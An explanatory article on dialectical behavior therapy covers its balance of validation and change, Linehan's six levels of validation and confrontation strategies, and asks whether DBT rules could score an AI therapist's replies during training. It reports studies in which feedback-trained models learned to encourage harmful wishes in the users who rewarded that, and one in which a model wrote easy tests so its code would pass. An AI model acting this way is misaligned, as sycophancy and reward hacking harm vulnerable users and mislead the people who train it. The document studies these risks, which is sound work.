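# Balancing validation and pressure for change in dialectical behavior therapy, and whether the balance could train an AI therapist

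## What problem was DBT's balance of acceptance and change meant to solve?

Dialectical behavior therapy (DBT) is a form of cognitive-behavioral therapy developed in the 1980s by the American psychologist Marsha Linehan for people at chronic risk of suicide. Many of these clients met the criteria for borderline personality disorder (BPD), which involves intense emotions, unstable relationships, an unsettled sense of self, impulsive behavior and repeated self-harm. Therapists have since adapted DBT to other problems, including substance dependence, binge eating and depression in older people. DBT's central idea is that therapists should accept clients as they are while helping them change. Linehan's 1993 manual explains in unusual detail how to do both, and researchers later built rating scales to check whether therapists follow it.

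Those rules may now have a second use in training the language models that companies offer as mental-health chatbots. Anyone who trains such a model needs a way to score its replies. Users' reactions are easy to collect but unreliable as scores, for reasons that Linehan and her colleagues encountered in human therapy long before chatbots.

### Two approaches that failed

Linehan first treated chronically suicidal clients with the standard cognitive and behavior therapy of the late 1970s, in which the therapist identifies the behavior and beliefs that keep a client miserable and works to replace them. *Dialectical Behavior Therapy in a Nutshell* (Dimeff and Linehan, 2001) reports that clients often experienced this focus on change as invalidating because it seemed to treat their responses as wrong, trivial or senseless. They withdrew from therapy, attacked the therapist, or alternated between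 the two.

*Doing Dialectical Behavior Therapy* (Koerner, 2012) describes how clients experience pressure to change. People who have failed to change many times panic at the prospect of failing again. The suggestion that they could change also seems insulting, because it implies that the therapist either has no idea how impossible change feels or believes, as others have, that they lack motivation or have a flawed personality. Clients respond with anger, which can easily lead to attacking the therapist, or with shame, which can easily lead to withdrawing.

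Very little pressure can be enough to overwhelm a client. Koerner describes Marie, a client in her mid-twenties with a history of near-lethal suicide attempts, who arrives at her third session about to lose her job. When the therapist asks what happened, Marie jerks angrily and kicks the coffee table, perhaps by accident. She then flushes, stops speaking, curls up in the chair and begins to bang her head on the armrest. Before they can discuss the crisis at work, the therapist has to judge the risk of suicide in someone who will hardly talk.

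Linehan then tried the opposite, an accepting stance in the tradition of Carl Rogers, a founder of humanistic psychology. She assumed that clients had the wisdom to solve their own problems. Clients objected to this as well, reasoning that a therapist who grasped how unbearable their lives were would not be content to leave those lives unchanged. Koerner writes that dropping the push for change also makes clients panic and despair that nothing will ever get better, and that they may then refuse the help on offer and demand help the therapist cannot give.

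All of this comes from clinical observation. *The Course and Evolution of Dialectical Behavior Therapy* (Linehan and Wilks, 2015) describes DBT's development as trial and error, driven mainly by clinical experience, so the history is better evidence of how the method arose than of whether it works.

Each approach had left out something true. Clients had understandable reasons for feeling and acting as they did, and their lives also had to change. Linehan insisted on both, and she called the treatment dialectical. *Emotion Regulation in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy* (Fassbinder, Schweiger and colleagues, 2016) traces the word to the philosophical idea that a thesis and its antithesis lead to a synthesis. In DBT it means treating two opposed positions as each partly true and looking for a response that respects both. Shireen Rizvi, a psychologist who trained under Linehan,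 gave the interviewer Abigail Rasol an example in *BPD Series, Episode 3* (2026): "Self-harm works for you, and we need to get it to stop."

The therapist looks for whatever mix of acceptance and change helps the client keep making progress, which need not mean equal time for each. The right mix can shift within minutes as the client goes from crisis to silence to attack. Dimeff and Linehan ask for a synthesis of the two within each interaction as well as across the treatment. If they are right, at least part of the balance should be visible in a short stretch of conversation.

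### The biosocial theory

Linehan's biosocial theory attributes these clients' strong reactions to emotion dysregulation, an inability to manage emotions despite one's best efforts. It attributes the dysregulation to two causes that reinforce each other.

One cause is biological. Koerner writes that some people react emotionally to slight triggers, react intensely, and take a long time to calm down. The other cause is an invalidating environment, in which other people regularly treat a person's valid responses as inaccurate, inappropriate or not worth taking seriously. In Rizvi and Rasol's interview, Rizvi says the two reinforce each other. A very sensitive child strains a family, which becomes more likely to dismiss the child's feelings, and the dismissal makes the child more sensitive still. Over time the child may learn that only extreme reactions get attention, learn to shut down, or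 start to dismiss their own feelings.

This can happen even when the family isn't cruel. Koerner compares two children who get too rowdy over a board game, one of whom has an attention disorder. A stern word from the kitchen settles the child without the disorder, but the other needs an adult to come in and coach every move. A highly sensitive child needs the same sort of coaching with emotions, and few parents know how to give it.

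The theory would account for both of Linehan's failures. Koerner likens a history of invalidation to life in a chamber with an electrified floor, where people learn to avoid whatever has brought a shock, including their own natural responses. A therapist's suggestion to behave differently can feel to them like another shock. Acceptance alone avoids the shock but does not teach the skills they never learned.

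The biological half has some direct support. Koerner cites data that people with BPD have more frequent, more intense and longer-lasting unpleasant emotional states. The environmental half is less settled. Childhood sexual abuse is the prototype of an invalidating environment, yet some people with BPD report no abuse and many abused children never develop BPD. Linehan replied that pervasive invalidation does the damage, whatever form it takes. Her explanation fits these cases but makes the claim harder to test, because almost any unhappy childhood contains some invalidation.

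### How the treatment is organized

Dimeff and Linehan found it extraordinarily difficult to teach new skills in the same hour that the therapist had to address the client's wish to die and the past week's suicidal behavior. Linehan therefore divided the treatment into four modes. Clients see an individual therapist every week, usually for 50 minutes. They also attend a weekly skills group, which Fassbinder and colleagues describe as a two-and-a-half-hour class with about eight clients and two trainers. It covers mindfulness, emotion regulation, dealing with other people, and getting through a crisis without making it worse. Between sessions, clients can call their individual therapist for help using these skills. In the fourth mode, the therapists meet weekly as a consultation team.

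A target hierarchy sets the order in which individual sessions address problems. Life-threatening behavior comes first, including suicide attempts and self-harm without intent to die. Next is behavior that interferes with therapy, such as arriving late or drunk, and this includes the therapist's lapses as well as the client's. Problems that harm the client's quality of life follow, such as drug use, unemployment and most relationship trouble. Building skills comes last. Clients usually want to talk about their quality of life, as Rizvi points out, so a therapist following the hierarchy must regularly raise something the client would rather not discuss.

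To do that without repeating the original failure, the therapist pairs acceptance strategies with change strategies. The acceptance strategies are mainly warmth and validation. Validation means telling or showing a client that a response makes sense and in what way, and Linehan distinguished six levels of it. The change strategies include problem solving, skills practice, exposure to feared situations, and rewards for new behavior. The therapist is warm and responsive by default but sometimes uses a blunt or humorous style that DBT calls irreverent.

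### What clients reward

Dimeff and Linehan report another early difficulty that bears directly on training chatbots. Clients often unintentionally rewarded therapists for harmful treatment and punished them for effective treatment. For example, a client stops attacking the therapist when the therapist moves from a frightening topic to a pleasant one, so the therapist learns to change the subject. Another client attempts suicide after the therapist refuses to recommend a hospital stay that would reinforce suicide threats, and the therapist learns to give in. *Strategies to Deal With Suicide and Non-suicidal Self-Injury in Borderline Personality Disorder* (Prada, Perroud and colleagues, 2018) describes a subtler case, in which the client becomes very friendly once the therapist abandons the target hierarchy and a recent episode of self-harm goes undiscussed.

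DBT guards against this with a consultation team. Its members don't face the client's anger or gratitude themselves, so they can notice when a colleague has begun to drift. A language model in training faces similar but more mechanical pressure, because the scores it receives directly determine how it will behave.

### How scores train a language model

A language model writes by choosing each next piece of text according to probabilities, which training adjusts. After the model first learns from large amounts of text, developers usually train it further on a training signal, a score that determines which outputs it will produce more or less often. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version in which people compare candidate responses and mark the one they prefer, and training makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. A second language model, called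 a judge model, can instead score responses against written criteria.

The score can cover a whole session or a single turn, meaning one uninterrupted contribution by therapist or client. Rating a whole session lets the rater see how things turned out. However, *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for managing a user's emotions, notes that one final reward cannot show which turn helped and which hurt. If a model gives sixty replies in a session and the session gets a low mark, the simplest training methods make all sixty less likely, including the good ones.

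Turn-level scores avoid this. *Doctor-R1* (2025), a system for training a model to question medical patients, uses a judge model to score every turn on eight dimensions from −5 to +5. The turn's score is normally a weighted average of the eight. But a turn below a set threshold on safety gets the maximum penalty, and one below that threshold on reasoning or accuracy gets a significant penalty, regardless of its other scores. The model receives a separate reward at the end of the conversation.

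Turn-level scores leave open how far ahead the training looks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reply given at turn *t* gets credit for its own score and for the scores that come after it:

*r*(*t*) + γ*r*(*t*+1) + γ²*r*(*t*+2) + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later scores count. Myopic training sets γ to zero, so each reply is judged on *r*(*t*) alone. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) recommends studying this kind of training as a safeguard for more capable future systems. In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so easy that the program would pass, and myopic training did not. A therapy model trained with credit for later scores might similarly learn to steer clients into a state where they give high scores.

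Myopic training can still produce a far-sighted therapist, because the score for a reply can include an overseer's forecast of how much good the reply will do later. Farquhar and colleagues call this non-myopic approval, and they require that the forecast not draw on what happened after the reply. They concede that the method does not address single replies that earn high scores they don't deserve, such as sycophantic replies that tell users what they want to hear. The method therefore depends heavily on who or what scores each reply.

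### Why the client's rating is a poor score

In Rizvi's example, a client says she hurt herself last week, that it is over, and that she wants to talk about a fight with a friend. The therapist answers that the fight matters, but they will have time for it only if the self-harm stops, so they must deal with that first. Over months, that reply may help keep the client alive. But she may well give it a thumbs-down if asked to rate it a minute later, and myopic training on her rating would make such replies rarer.

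In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. Some of these users told the chatbot they had a strong wish to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and approved of replies that supported the wish. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging them. When only 2% of the users rated replies this way, the model learned to recognize those users and encourage only them. The researchers designed the simulated users to give these ratings, so the result shows how such ratings affect training but doesn't show how common they are.

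*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 real conversations from Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. The researchers continued the conversations with simulated users and picked the chatbot's replies according to different goals. Picking for signs of therapeutic progress, such as insight or a commitment to change, raised the rates of insight and negative feeling by about one percentage point each and cut the rate at which users agreed with the chatbot by about four points. Picking replies that won agreement and appreciation reduced signs of distress, but users also wrote less, and the researchers concluded that they were disclosing less and were no better off. These effects are small and come from simulated users, but they are in the direction that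 DBT's history would suggest.

Replacing the thumbs-up with a measure of mood does not obviously help. *EIBench* rewards each reply according to how a simulated user's emotions change after it. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026), on a counseling model, combines a reward for improved emotion with one for moving the counseling forward, and the second is larger when the client already feels good. Under this combined reward, insisting on discussing the self-harm in Rizvi's example would probably earn nothing for emotion and little for progress.

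The alternative is to wait and see who gets better. *Cognitive-behavioral treatment of chronically parasuicidal borderline patients* (1991), the first randomized trial of DBT, found less self-harm than under usual care. Researchers assessed clients every four months for a year. That is enough for a trial, but a model would have only a handful of results per client from which to learn which of thousands of replies helped. Zhu and colleagues ran into the same problem with a much more frequent outcome, whether users came back to the chatbot. Selecting replies directly for predicted return improved predicted return less than half as much as selecting them using a mixture of more immediate signals.

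### What a clinical rulebook could add

Written clinical rules make it possible to score a therapist's reply immediately, whether or not it pleases the client. A judge model given the target hierarchy could approve the therapist's reply in Rizvi's example before the client responds. The rule is based on clinical experience that talking about self-harm first helps the client later. This is close to what Farquhar and colleagues mean by non-myopic approval, and DBT's manual is a promising source of it because Linehan wrote it for situations in which a client's immediate reaction misleads the therapist. The manual also addresses the opposite error, since a model trained only to resist pleasing people could start scolding them, which is roughly how Linehan's first attempt went wrong.

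*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) observes that methods based on explicit principles still generally judge isolated outputs and neglect how a conversation develops or affects someone over time. A DBT rule can take account of the conversation so far, but for effects over the following months it relies on the judgment of the clinicians who wrote it, which may be wrong for some clients. A model might also learn to produce the phrases a judge model associates with good therapy. How serious these problems are depends on the particular rules, beginning with what DBT counts as validation.

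## What counts as validation in DBT, and when is it withheld?

In DBT, validating a response means only conveying that it makes sense, "and in what way". In everyday speech, the word often means agreeing with someone or making them feel good about themselves, but a DBT therapist can validate a response without liking it or wanting it to continue. In Rizvi and Rasol's interview, Rizvi would tell a client that her self-harm makes sense because nothing else helps her feel better in the moment. The therapist can sincerely offer this explanation while working to end the self-harm.

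Psychiatric Times' *Validation of Minoritized Experiences* describes DBT as arguably the first psychotherapy to operationalize validation, or define it closely enough for therapists to practice it and observers to recognize it. Linehan gave her main account of validation in the chapter "Validation and Psychotherapy" in *Empathy reconsidered* (1997), edited by Arthur Bohart and Leslie Greenberg.

Praise differs from validation because it judges a response to be good. It can also backfire. Edwards-Powell (2014), in *Where Angels Fear to Tread*, a set of training slides for social workers, warns against presenting what a client does in a positive light. The client may conclude that her actual behavior must be completely unacceptable, or that the therapist is naive.

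Validating a client is also different from agreeing with her. Suppose a client says her boss is a jerk, and the therapist answers that he does sound like a creep. The client may enjoy hearing this, but *Dialectical Behavior Therapy Adherence Checklist for Individual Therapy (DBT AC-I) Training Manual* (Harned, Schmidt and Korslund, 2021) counts calling a client's boss "a creep" as an error. A rater marks each of the checklist's 26 items 1 or 0 for the whole session, and one item covers whether the therapist describes events without judging people. A validating reply would say what the boss did and why it hurt.

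### Two tests of validity

Linehan's chapter in *Empathy reconsidered* describes two ways a response can be valid. It can fit the facts and follow sensibly from them (validity by antecedents), or it can help the client reach her goals (validity by consequences).

A response may pass one test and fail the other. If a manager unfairly blames a client for a lost order, her anger fits the facts, but shouting at him in front of customers may get her fired from a job she wants to keep. Conversely, a tenant who misreads a letter and thinks the rent is due today may avoid a late fee by paying early.

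Whether a behavior is valid in terms of its consequences depends on the goal and the period of time considered. In a textbook chapter on validation, Swales and Heard give the example of self-harm. For some clients, self-harm is the only way they have learned to reduce an unbearable emotion, so it is valid for that short-term goal but not for the long-term goal of becoming more stable and in control. Swales and Heard also describe a client whose family or carers respond to her legitimate requests for care only when she harms herself. In that environment, self-harm is a valid way of getting care. The therapist's job is to work out with the client which aspects of the behavior are valid.

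In *Levels of Validation*, a short training video, Linehan calls it "super easy" to communicate that one understands a response's causes, because everything has causes. Edwards-Powell's slides give a similar rule, that all behavior is valid in some sense, though not in every sense. One could object that a therapist could then truthfully say "that makes sense" about anything anyone does, and a client would learn nothing from hearing it.

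The second half of the definition, "and in what way", addresses this. A therapist can always say that a response makes sense, so Harned and colleagues also require a specific reason, which may be wrong. They mark a therapist down for telling a client that of course she has trouble tolerating emotions, because she has borderline personality disorder. That only labels her with a diagnosis. To pass, the therapist has to connect a specific response to a specific cause, for example by telling a client that her fear of crying in the session is understandable because her parents punished her for showing sadness. The client can check that against her own memory and disagree.

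It also helps to consider the parts of a client's response separately. Edwards-Powell distinguishes between validating emotions, behavior and thoughts, and often some of these are valid when others are not. One of Harned and colleagues' model replies is to a client who constantly calls and texts her boyfriend. The therapist says she knows the client does this because she is terrified of losing him. The therapist takes the terror seriously and explains the calls, but leaves open whether calling so often is a good idea.

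### The six levels

Linehan describes six levels of validation, V1 to V6. Each is more complete than the one before and depends on at least some of those below it. An invented example shows how they differ. A woman who was due to start her skills group on Tuesday tells her therapist that she got as far as the door, heard people laughing inside and went home. The replies below are also invented, to fit Linehan's levels.

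| Level | What the therapist does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | Listens attentively and shows interest | "What happened when you got to the door?" |
| V2 | Reflects back accurately, without judgment | "So you heard them laughing, and you turned around." |
| V3 | Puts into words what the client has not said | "I wonder if you thought they were laughing at you." |
| V4 | Explains the response by the client's history or biology | "Kids at school mocked you for years, so of course laughter sounds like a threat." |
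| V5 | Shows that the response is reasonable in the present situation | "Most people get nervous walking into a room where everyone else already knows each other." |
| V6 | Treats the client as a capable equal | "I was disappointed that you left, because I think you could have handled that room." |

The therapist doesn't approve of going home in any of these six replies, and can follow each of them with the next question, which will probably be how to get her through the door next week.

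The other levels depend on V1 and V2, even though these two look like ordinary good manners. In the video, Linehan points out that nobody can validate a person without first paying attention to them. V2 also lets the client correct a misunderstanding before the therapist builds an explanation on it.

At V3, which Linehan describes in the video as reading other people's minds, the therapist risks guessing wrong about what the client feels. A correct guess shows the client that her reaction was understandable enough for someone else to predict, and a wrong one does little harm if she can reject it. Insisting on the guess can do harm, because many DBT clients grew up with people who told them what they really felt. Edwards-Powell lists insisting on one's own perception of a client's feelings among the things a validating therapist must not do.

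In V4 and V5, the therapist explains why a client's response makes sense, pointing to her past or biology in V4 and to her current situation in V5. V5 also includes telling a client that she has read a situation correctly, or responding to a "should" statement. In an example from Harned and colleagues, a client says she should be better by now, and the therapist replies that it makes sense that she still has work to do, since she has been in DBT for only a few months.

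V6, which Linehan called radical genuineness, is the hardest to summarize because it is mostly a manner. Harned and colleagues ask whether the therapist behaves naturally, roughly as she would with friends or family, while still delivering the treatment. A therapist fails by being overly professional, using an overly soothing voice or treating the client as fragile. Edwards-Powell adds that a therapist who holds back the truth as she sees it also treats the client as unable to cope. In the video, Linehan stresses equality. A therapist can say that everyone makes mistakes without approving of the client's. Linehan adds that clients always feel invalidated when someone treats them as though something is seriously wrong with them.

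This makes V6 an awkward fit for a list headed "acceptance". In the table's example, the therapist expresses disappointment and an expectation, which a client might hear as pressure. It counts as validation because the therapist assumes the client can hear an honest reaction and do better next time.

Harned and colleagues require V5 and V6 in every session. They require V4 only when the client's history or biology clearly shaped the response, or when the response was not valid in the present situation. The checklist has no separate items for V1 to V3.

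Teachers of DBT differ slightly on how to choose a level of validation. Psychiatric Times reports that clinicians learn to validate at the highest level possible, while Bell, in *Validation*, holds that the most effective level is the one that fits the situation and the goals of therapy. The two pieces of advice agree more often than they seem to, because a higher level is only possible if what it asserts is true. They conflict when a client has barely begun to describe what happened. Bell's advice is safer in that case, because a therapist who tells the client that anyone would feel that way, before finding out what she felt, is attempting V5 without the listening it depends on.

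### The alley

Linehan illustrated the difference between V4 and V5 with a woman who was once raped in an alley and is afraid to walk down a dark one. A companion using V4 could say that her fear is understandable after what happened to her. A companion using V5 could say that of course she is afraid, because dark alleys are dangerous.

Both statements are true, and the V4 reply sounds more sympathetic, but it can still insult her. It implies that someone without her history would walk down the alley without fear, so her fear must come from her past rather than from any real danger. She has judged the danger correctly, and her companion has treated that judgment as a symptom. If a client has heard for years that her reactions are excessive, this reply repeats the message more gently.

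Harned and colleagues turned this into a scoring rule under which a therapist who uses V4 when V5 was possible fails the V5 item. In their example, a client's boyfriend has left her, and the therapist says that of course she is upset, given how often people she cared about have rejected her. The therapist gets a 0 and should have said, "Anyone would be devastated by this."

The opposite error is to offer V5 when it isn't true. Telling a client that a safe place is dangerous would confirm a fear that limits her life. She needs V4 instead, and Harned and colleagues give an example very close to Linehan's. A client says it is stupid that she gets so afraid in parking garages, and the right reply is that her fear makes total sense because she was raped in one.

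An appeal to history is right in the garage but wrong in the alley, mainly because the facts differ. Most people feel little fear in a busy parking garage at noon, so only the client's past can explain hers. She is also calling herself stupid, so she needs some other explanation for her fear. Many people would be uneasy in an empty garage at midnight, and by Harned and colleagues' rule the therapist should say so. Anyone scoring the reply would have to know which kind of garage the client meant, and the conversation may never have established it.

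The distinction matters especially for clients whose troubles come from how other people treat them. Psychiatric Times contrasts distress caused by systemic problems with distress caused solely by mistaken thinking, as when a person with panic disorder takes a fast heartbeat for a heart attack. If a client is facing discrimination at work and her therapist attributes her anger to earlier experiences of rejection, the explanation may be accurate, but it leaves out what her employer is doing now.

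### Words and deeds

DBT calls it explicit validation when a therapist says that a client's response makes sense, and functional validation when the therapist acts as though it does. If a client says she is frightened of losing her home, the therapist can validate the fear explicitly by telling her it is reasonable, and functionally by asking when the rent is due and starting to work on the problem.

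Sometimes only the second kind is enough. Suppose a client faces eviction on Friday, and her therapist spends the hour reflecting, accurately and warmly, how frightening that must be. Each sentence is validating on its own. But over the hour, the therapist has treated the eviction as a feeling to talk about, when the client's fear was a correct signal that she had to act before Friday. Linehan's purely accepting therapy went wrong in the same way on a larger scale.

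Harned and colleagues use a similar eviction to show how therapists go wrong in solving problems, and their examples also apply to functional validation. One therapist suggests that the client "radically accept" being homeless before they have tried anything else. (Radical acceptance is a DBT skill for facing facts that one can't change.) Another offers practical help, telling the client to find a job or borrow from her parents. But this client has not worked or spoken to her parents in years, and the rent is due by the end of the week. The second therapist has moved to action, as functional validation requires, but such action can invalidate a client as much as a remark can, because it shows that the therapist hasn't grasped how bad things are.

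In functional validation, the therapist takes the distress behind a client's request seriously by working on its causes. This doesn't mean granting every request, such as one for a hospital stay that would reinforce suicide threats.

This makes it hard to score validation from a therapist's words alone. Depending on whether the client's situation calls for action and how much the two have already talked, a reply with no validating phrase, such as "Get the letter out and let's call your landlord now," may be the most validating thing the therapist could say, while one full of understanding may be the least.

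### Five functions

In her chapter in *Empathy reconsidered*, Linehan gave validation five functions. The most familiar is to balance change. Rizvi and Rasol's interview has a compact example, in which a client has shut down during the session. The therapist says this makes sense because other people have punished her for showing emotion, and then continues, "I can't help you if you're shut down." They will have to find some way for her to express herself. The validation prepares the client for a demand that follows it immediately. (How much validation a given amount of pressure needs is a matter of moment-to-moment judgment.)

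Validation also strengthens the relationship between client and therapist, which helps the client stay through the harder parts of treatment, and it teaches her to validate herself. People who have absorbed others' contempt for their feelings, like the woman who calls her own fear stupid, need to hear repeatedly how to judge a reaction by its causes and the facts. In the video, Linehan says she wants clients to learn the six levels too, so that they can validate other people.

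Validation also gives the client feedback. When a therapist confirms that a client has read a situation correctly, the client learns something about the situation and about her own judgment. This works only if the therapist distinguishes between more and less reasonable reactions, because a client who is told that all her reactions are equally reasonable learns nothing from it.

The last function, which reflects Linehan's behaviorism, is to strengthen clinical progress. Harned and colleagues define reinforcement as any consequence that makes a behavior more likely, and they list validation as one, along with praise, approval and attention. Bell likewise describes using validation to shape skillful behavior. If a client who usually falls silent manages one sentence about what she is feeling, a therapist who responds at once with real understanding makes a second sentence more likely.

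Trainers often mention calming as another purpose of validation. Edwards-Powell gives it as the immediate goal when a client is too upset to talk about anything else. *The who and what of validation*, a report of an experiment, explains that, in theory, validation lowers the intensity of an emotion so that the client can then learn and use skills for managing it. It also notes that researchers have done little to test how or why validation works. Linehan's five functions are therefore better read as a clinician's account of what she was trying to achieve than as established effects.

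### When to hold back

If validation can reinforce behavior, it can also reinforce the wrong behavior. Linehan limits it largely for that reason, and because validation must be true.

The therapist should not validate what is invalid. Harned and colleagues mention a client who thinks, shortly before a suicide attempt, that her family would be better off without her. The therapist can acknowledge how exhausted and burdensome the client feels, but cannot only say that her conclusion makes sense, because it is false and believing it may kill her. Harned and colleagues also fail a therapist who declares her own view correct and the client's wrong without looking for what is valid in the client's view. So the therapist has to acknowledge the despair while challenging the conclusion.

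Even when validation would be true, a therapist should not offer it straight after dysfunctional behavior that it reinforces. Suppose a therapist is brisk in most sessions but becomes especially tender whenever a client reports having cut herself. If that tenderness helps keep the cutting going, each sincere expression of understanding makes another episode more likely. A therapist following Linehan's rule would still ask about the cutting, assess the danger and work on preventing another episode, since DBT requires all of that after any self-harm, but would do so matter-of-factly and save the extra warmth for another moment.

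The rule applies only when the validation is what maintains the behavior, and often it isn't. Harned and colleagues point out that a therapist can't change the physical relief that some clients get from self-harm. If relief is the only thing maintaining the behavior, withholding validation removes no reinforcement and deprives the client of some understanding.

A DBT therapist uses chain analysis to find out why a client self-harms. The therapist reconstructs a single episode step by step, from what made the client vulnerable and what set the episode off, through each thought and feeling, to what happened afterward. Two clients might describe the same episode in the same words but need opposite responses, because one cuts for relief and the other, perhaps without realizing it, cuts for the care that follows.

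The rule is hardest on the client Swales and Heard describe, whose environment offers care only when she harms herself. She has as good a claim as anyone to hear that her self-harm makes sense. But a therapist who becomes markedly warmer each time she reports it rewards self-harm with care, as her environment does. The therapist can avoid this by responding to her need for care when she asks for it in any other way, so that she no longer has to harm herself to get it.

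Conversely, therapists are meant to tie validation to progress, giving it most readily when the client does something new or difficult. Harned and colleagues caution that a consequence is a reinforcer only if it strengthens the behavior in that particular client, and some clients don't respond to a therapist's warmth. They add that praise loses its force when a therapist uses so much of it that it sounds phony.

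Strong emotion makes this hard to apply. Edwards-Powell tells therapists not to interrupt work on change for lengthy validation whenever strong feelings arise, because the interruption can reward avoidance. If a client cries each time the conversation nears last week's overdose, and the therapist responds each time with ten minutes of sympathy, the client never has to discuss the overdose. The same slides also recommend validation for calming a client who is too upset to talk about anything else. These recommendations can both be right if the validation is brief and leads back to the subject. The therapist may say the same thing in either case, and only the next few minutes show whether it helped the client return to the subject or avoid it.

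Under V6, the therapist should be spontaneous and genuine, but under the rules on timing she should consider what her sympathy will reinforce before she shows it. This is uncomfortable, because a client who realized that her therapist was deliberately limiting her warmth might reasonably feel managed. The concern is smaller because the rules govern when a therapist says something true and never require her to say something false. Withholding validation also differs from invalidating, since a therapist who asks a plain question about the cutting has not called the client's pain trivial. Still, a client with a long history of invalidation may not notice the difference, and under Linehan's rules the therapist must judge whether the client will.

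The therapist can usually pick out the part of a response that deserves validation and validate that, rather than stay silent. Linehan's example is an employee who cries at work and wants to stop. Her crying may be valid by its antecedents, if her supervisor has just criticized her harshly, but it is not valid by its consequences if it undermines her standing in a job she cares about. Telling her that crying is natural and nothing to worry about dismisses her goal, while telling her that she needs to get it under control dismisses her hurt and probably confirms her suspicion that other people don't react this way.

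A single reply can respect both the client's crying and her wish to stop. The therapist might say that plenty of people would cry after criticism like that, that it also makes sense not to want to cry in front of her colleagues, and that they could work out what to do the next time she feels the tears coming. The first part normalizes the crying, and the second validates the wish to stop, which is as much her response as the crying was. By offering to plan for next time, the therapist starts to help and so treats that wish as worth acting on.

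## When does DBT call for pressure, confrontation or irreverence?

Offering to plan for the next time the employee cries is already mild pressure, because it assumes that the employee will do something different. DBT's change strategies range from offers like this one to open confrontation and deliberately withdrawing warmth. Eight items in Harned and colleagues' checklist concern pressure. Two of them, generating solutions and getting the client to do something new, apply in every session, and the other six only under certain conditions. When those conditions arise, a therapist can fail by holding back as well as by pressing badly, so a therapist who is always gentle may score poorly.

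### Asking for something new

When a client brings a problem, the therapist helps her find solutions and judge whether they are realistic. The client facing eviction, for example, needs a realistic plan for housing and ways to get through the week without making things worse. Harned and colleagues want the client to come up with as many of the solutions as she can, with the therapist contributing more when the client knows few skills or is in a severe crisis. A therapist who supplies most of the solutions when the client could have done so fails the item, however good the ideas are. This rule makes sense because the client will have to solve her next problem without a therapist in the room.

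The client also has to do something differently during the session. She might rehearse a difficult phone call, practice a skill, or replace "they were jerks" with a description of what they did. Homework does not count toward this item, and neither does agreeing that a change would be a good idea.

Clients often refuse what the therapist asks, and the therapist has to persist. In one of the checklist manual's examples, a client refuses to talk about a recent hospital stay, and the therapist fails for letting the matter drop. A therapist passes by asking again, trying to find out what is in the way, and saying openly that the two of them want opposite things, even if the client never does what was asked. The rule guards against a problem Dimeff and Linehan described, in which a client's refusals train the therapist to change the subject. Edwards-Powell's advice about avoidance is "don't let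 it work!" Her slides say that to stop unhelpful behavior in a session, the therapist should point it out, tell the client what to do instead, have the client practice it, and then reward the new response every time it appears.

Persistence can also go wrong. In *A Qualitative Evaluation of Young People's, Parents' and Carers' Experiences* (2021), an interview study at a specialist DBT service, one young client complained that the therapist kept asking the same questions, even when the client was too dissociated (cut off from the surroundings) to answer. This is only one client's account, but it suggests that a therapist can easily miss the difference between a client who won't answer and one who can't, since both may be silent. The therapist could tell them apart by trying to find out what is in the way, as the checklist manual requires, but not by repeating the question.

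### Getting a commitment

A therapist asks the client for an explicit commitment before treatment proper begins, after any suicidal or life-threatening behavior, and whenever they have agreed on something for the client to do outside therapy. If the client already clearly agrees, one direct question may be enough, such as whether she is committed to getting rid of her alcohol as soon as she gets home.

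If she doesn't agree, DBT offers several ways to persuade her. The therapist can go through the pros and cons with her, or play devil's advocate by arguing against the change so that she makes the case for it. The therapist can also get her to agree to something small and then ask for more (foot-in-the-door), or ask for a great deal, expecting a refusal, and settle for less (door-in-the-face). Salespeople also use the last two, which may make a reader uneasy, but these methods are easier to defend when they serve a goal the client chose. Edwards-Powell also tells therapists to remind clients of earlier commitments, and to stress that clients are free to choose but lack good alternatives.

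Once the client commits, the therapist has to ask what might get in the way and help her plan for it. Harned and colleagues give an example of a therapist failing to do this. A client says that she'll try not to harm herself but can't promise if she gets really stressed, and the therapist answers, "just do your best." The reply is kind, and she would probably welcome it, but it leaves her without a plan for times of severe stress, when her commitment is likely to fail.

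### Challenging a thought, staying with a feeling

The therapist challenges a mistaken thought only when the thought helps cause a behavior that treatment is trying to change, or is itself seriously harmful to the client, as when repeatedly thinking "I am stupid" fills her with shame. The challenge can be a flat contradiction or a series of questions about what the thought assumes and what evidence supports it. Remarking on the thought without helping the client reconsider it is not enough.

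Sometimes ignoring the thought works better, either because something more urgent needs the time or because discussion rewards it.

Therapists use exposure to put the same pressure on a client's avoidance of emotion. DBT has formal exposure procedures, but in ordinary sessions therapists use an informal version that lasts perhaps several minutes. It is appropriate only when avoiding emotion is a high-priority problem for this client and she is obviously doing it now, for example by describing something terrible in a flat voice or by changing the subject. The therapist points this out, names the emotion, returns to whatever prompted it, and coaches her to feel it without escaping. If she slumps in her chair, the therapist may ask her to sit up. They continue until she learns something, perhaps that she can bear the feeling for longer than she expected, or that the therapist won't punish her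 for crying.

A therapist may press a client to face a feeling, ask more than once, and block her usual ways of escaping it. If the therapist stops before the client has learned anything, she may conclude that escape was what helped. But she can still refuse, because forcing her to face the feeling is also bad practice.

Therapists avoid feelings too. In *Finding a Dialectical Balance Between Process and Procedure*, a commentary on a published DBT case, Gillian, Aguirre and Tirpak (2022) wondered whether the therapist had found it hard to leave pauses for the patient's emotions. They write that because DBT can be so emotionally charged, it is easy to "duck behind technical interventions" without realizing it. A therapist who fills each silence with another exercise looks focused on change but may be helping the client avoid emotions she needs to feel.

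### Direct confrontation

Harned and colleagues use "confrontation" only for a direct, explicit challenge that gets the client's attention and conveys how serious a problem behavior is. Most discussion of such behavior is not confrontation, even when the subject is grim. The therapist should confront the client when she does not seem to take the behavior seriously, as when she jokes about driving drunk, or when the behavior is so bad that it has to stop, as when she punches the wall of the therapist's office. If coaching or some other strategy would deal with the behavior, the therapist should use that instead.

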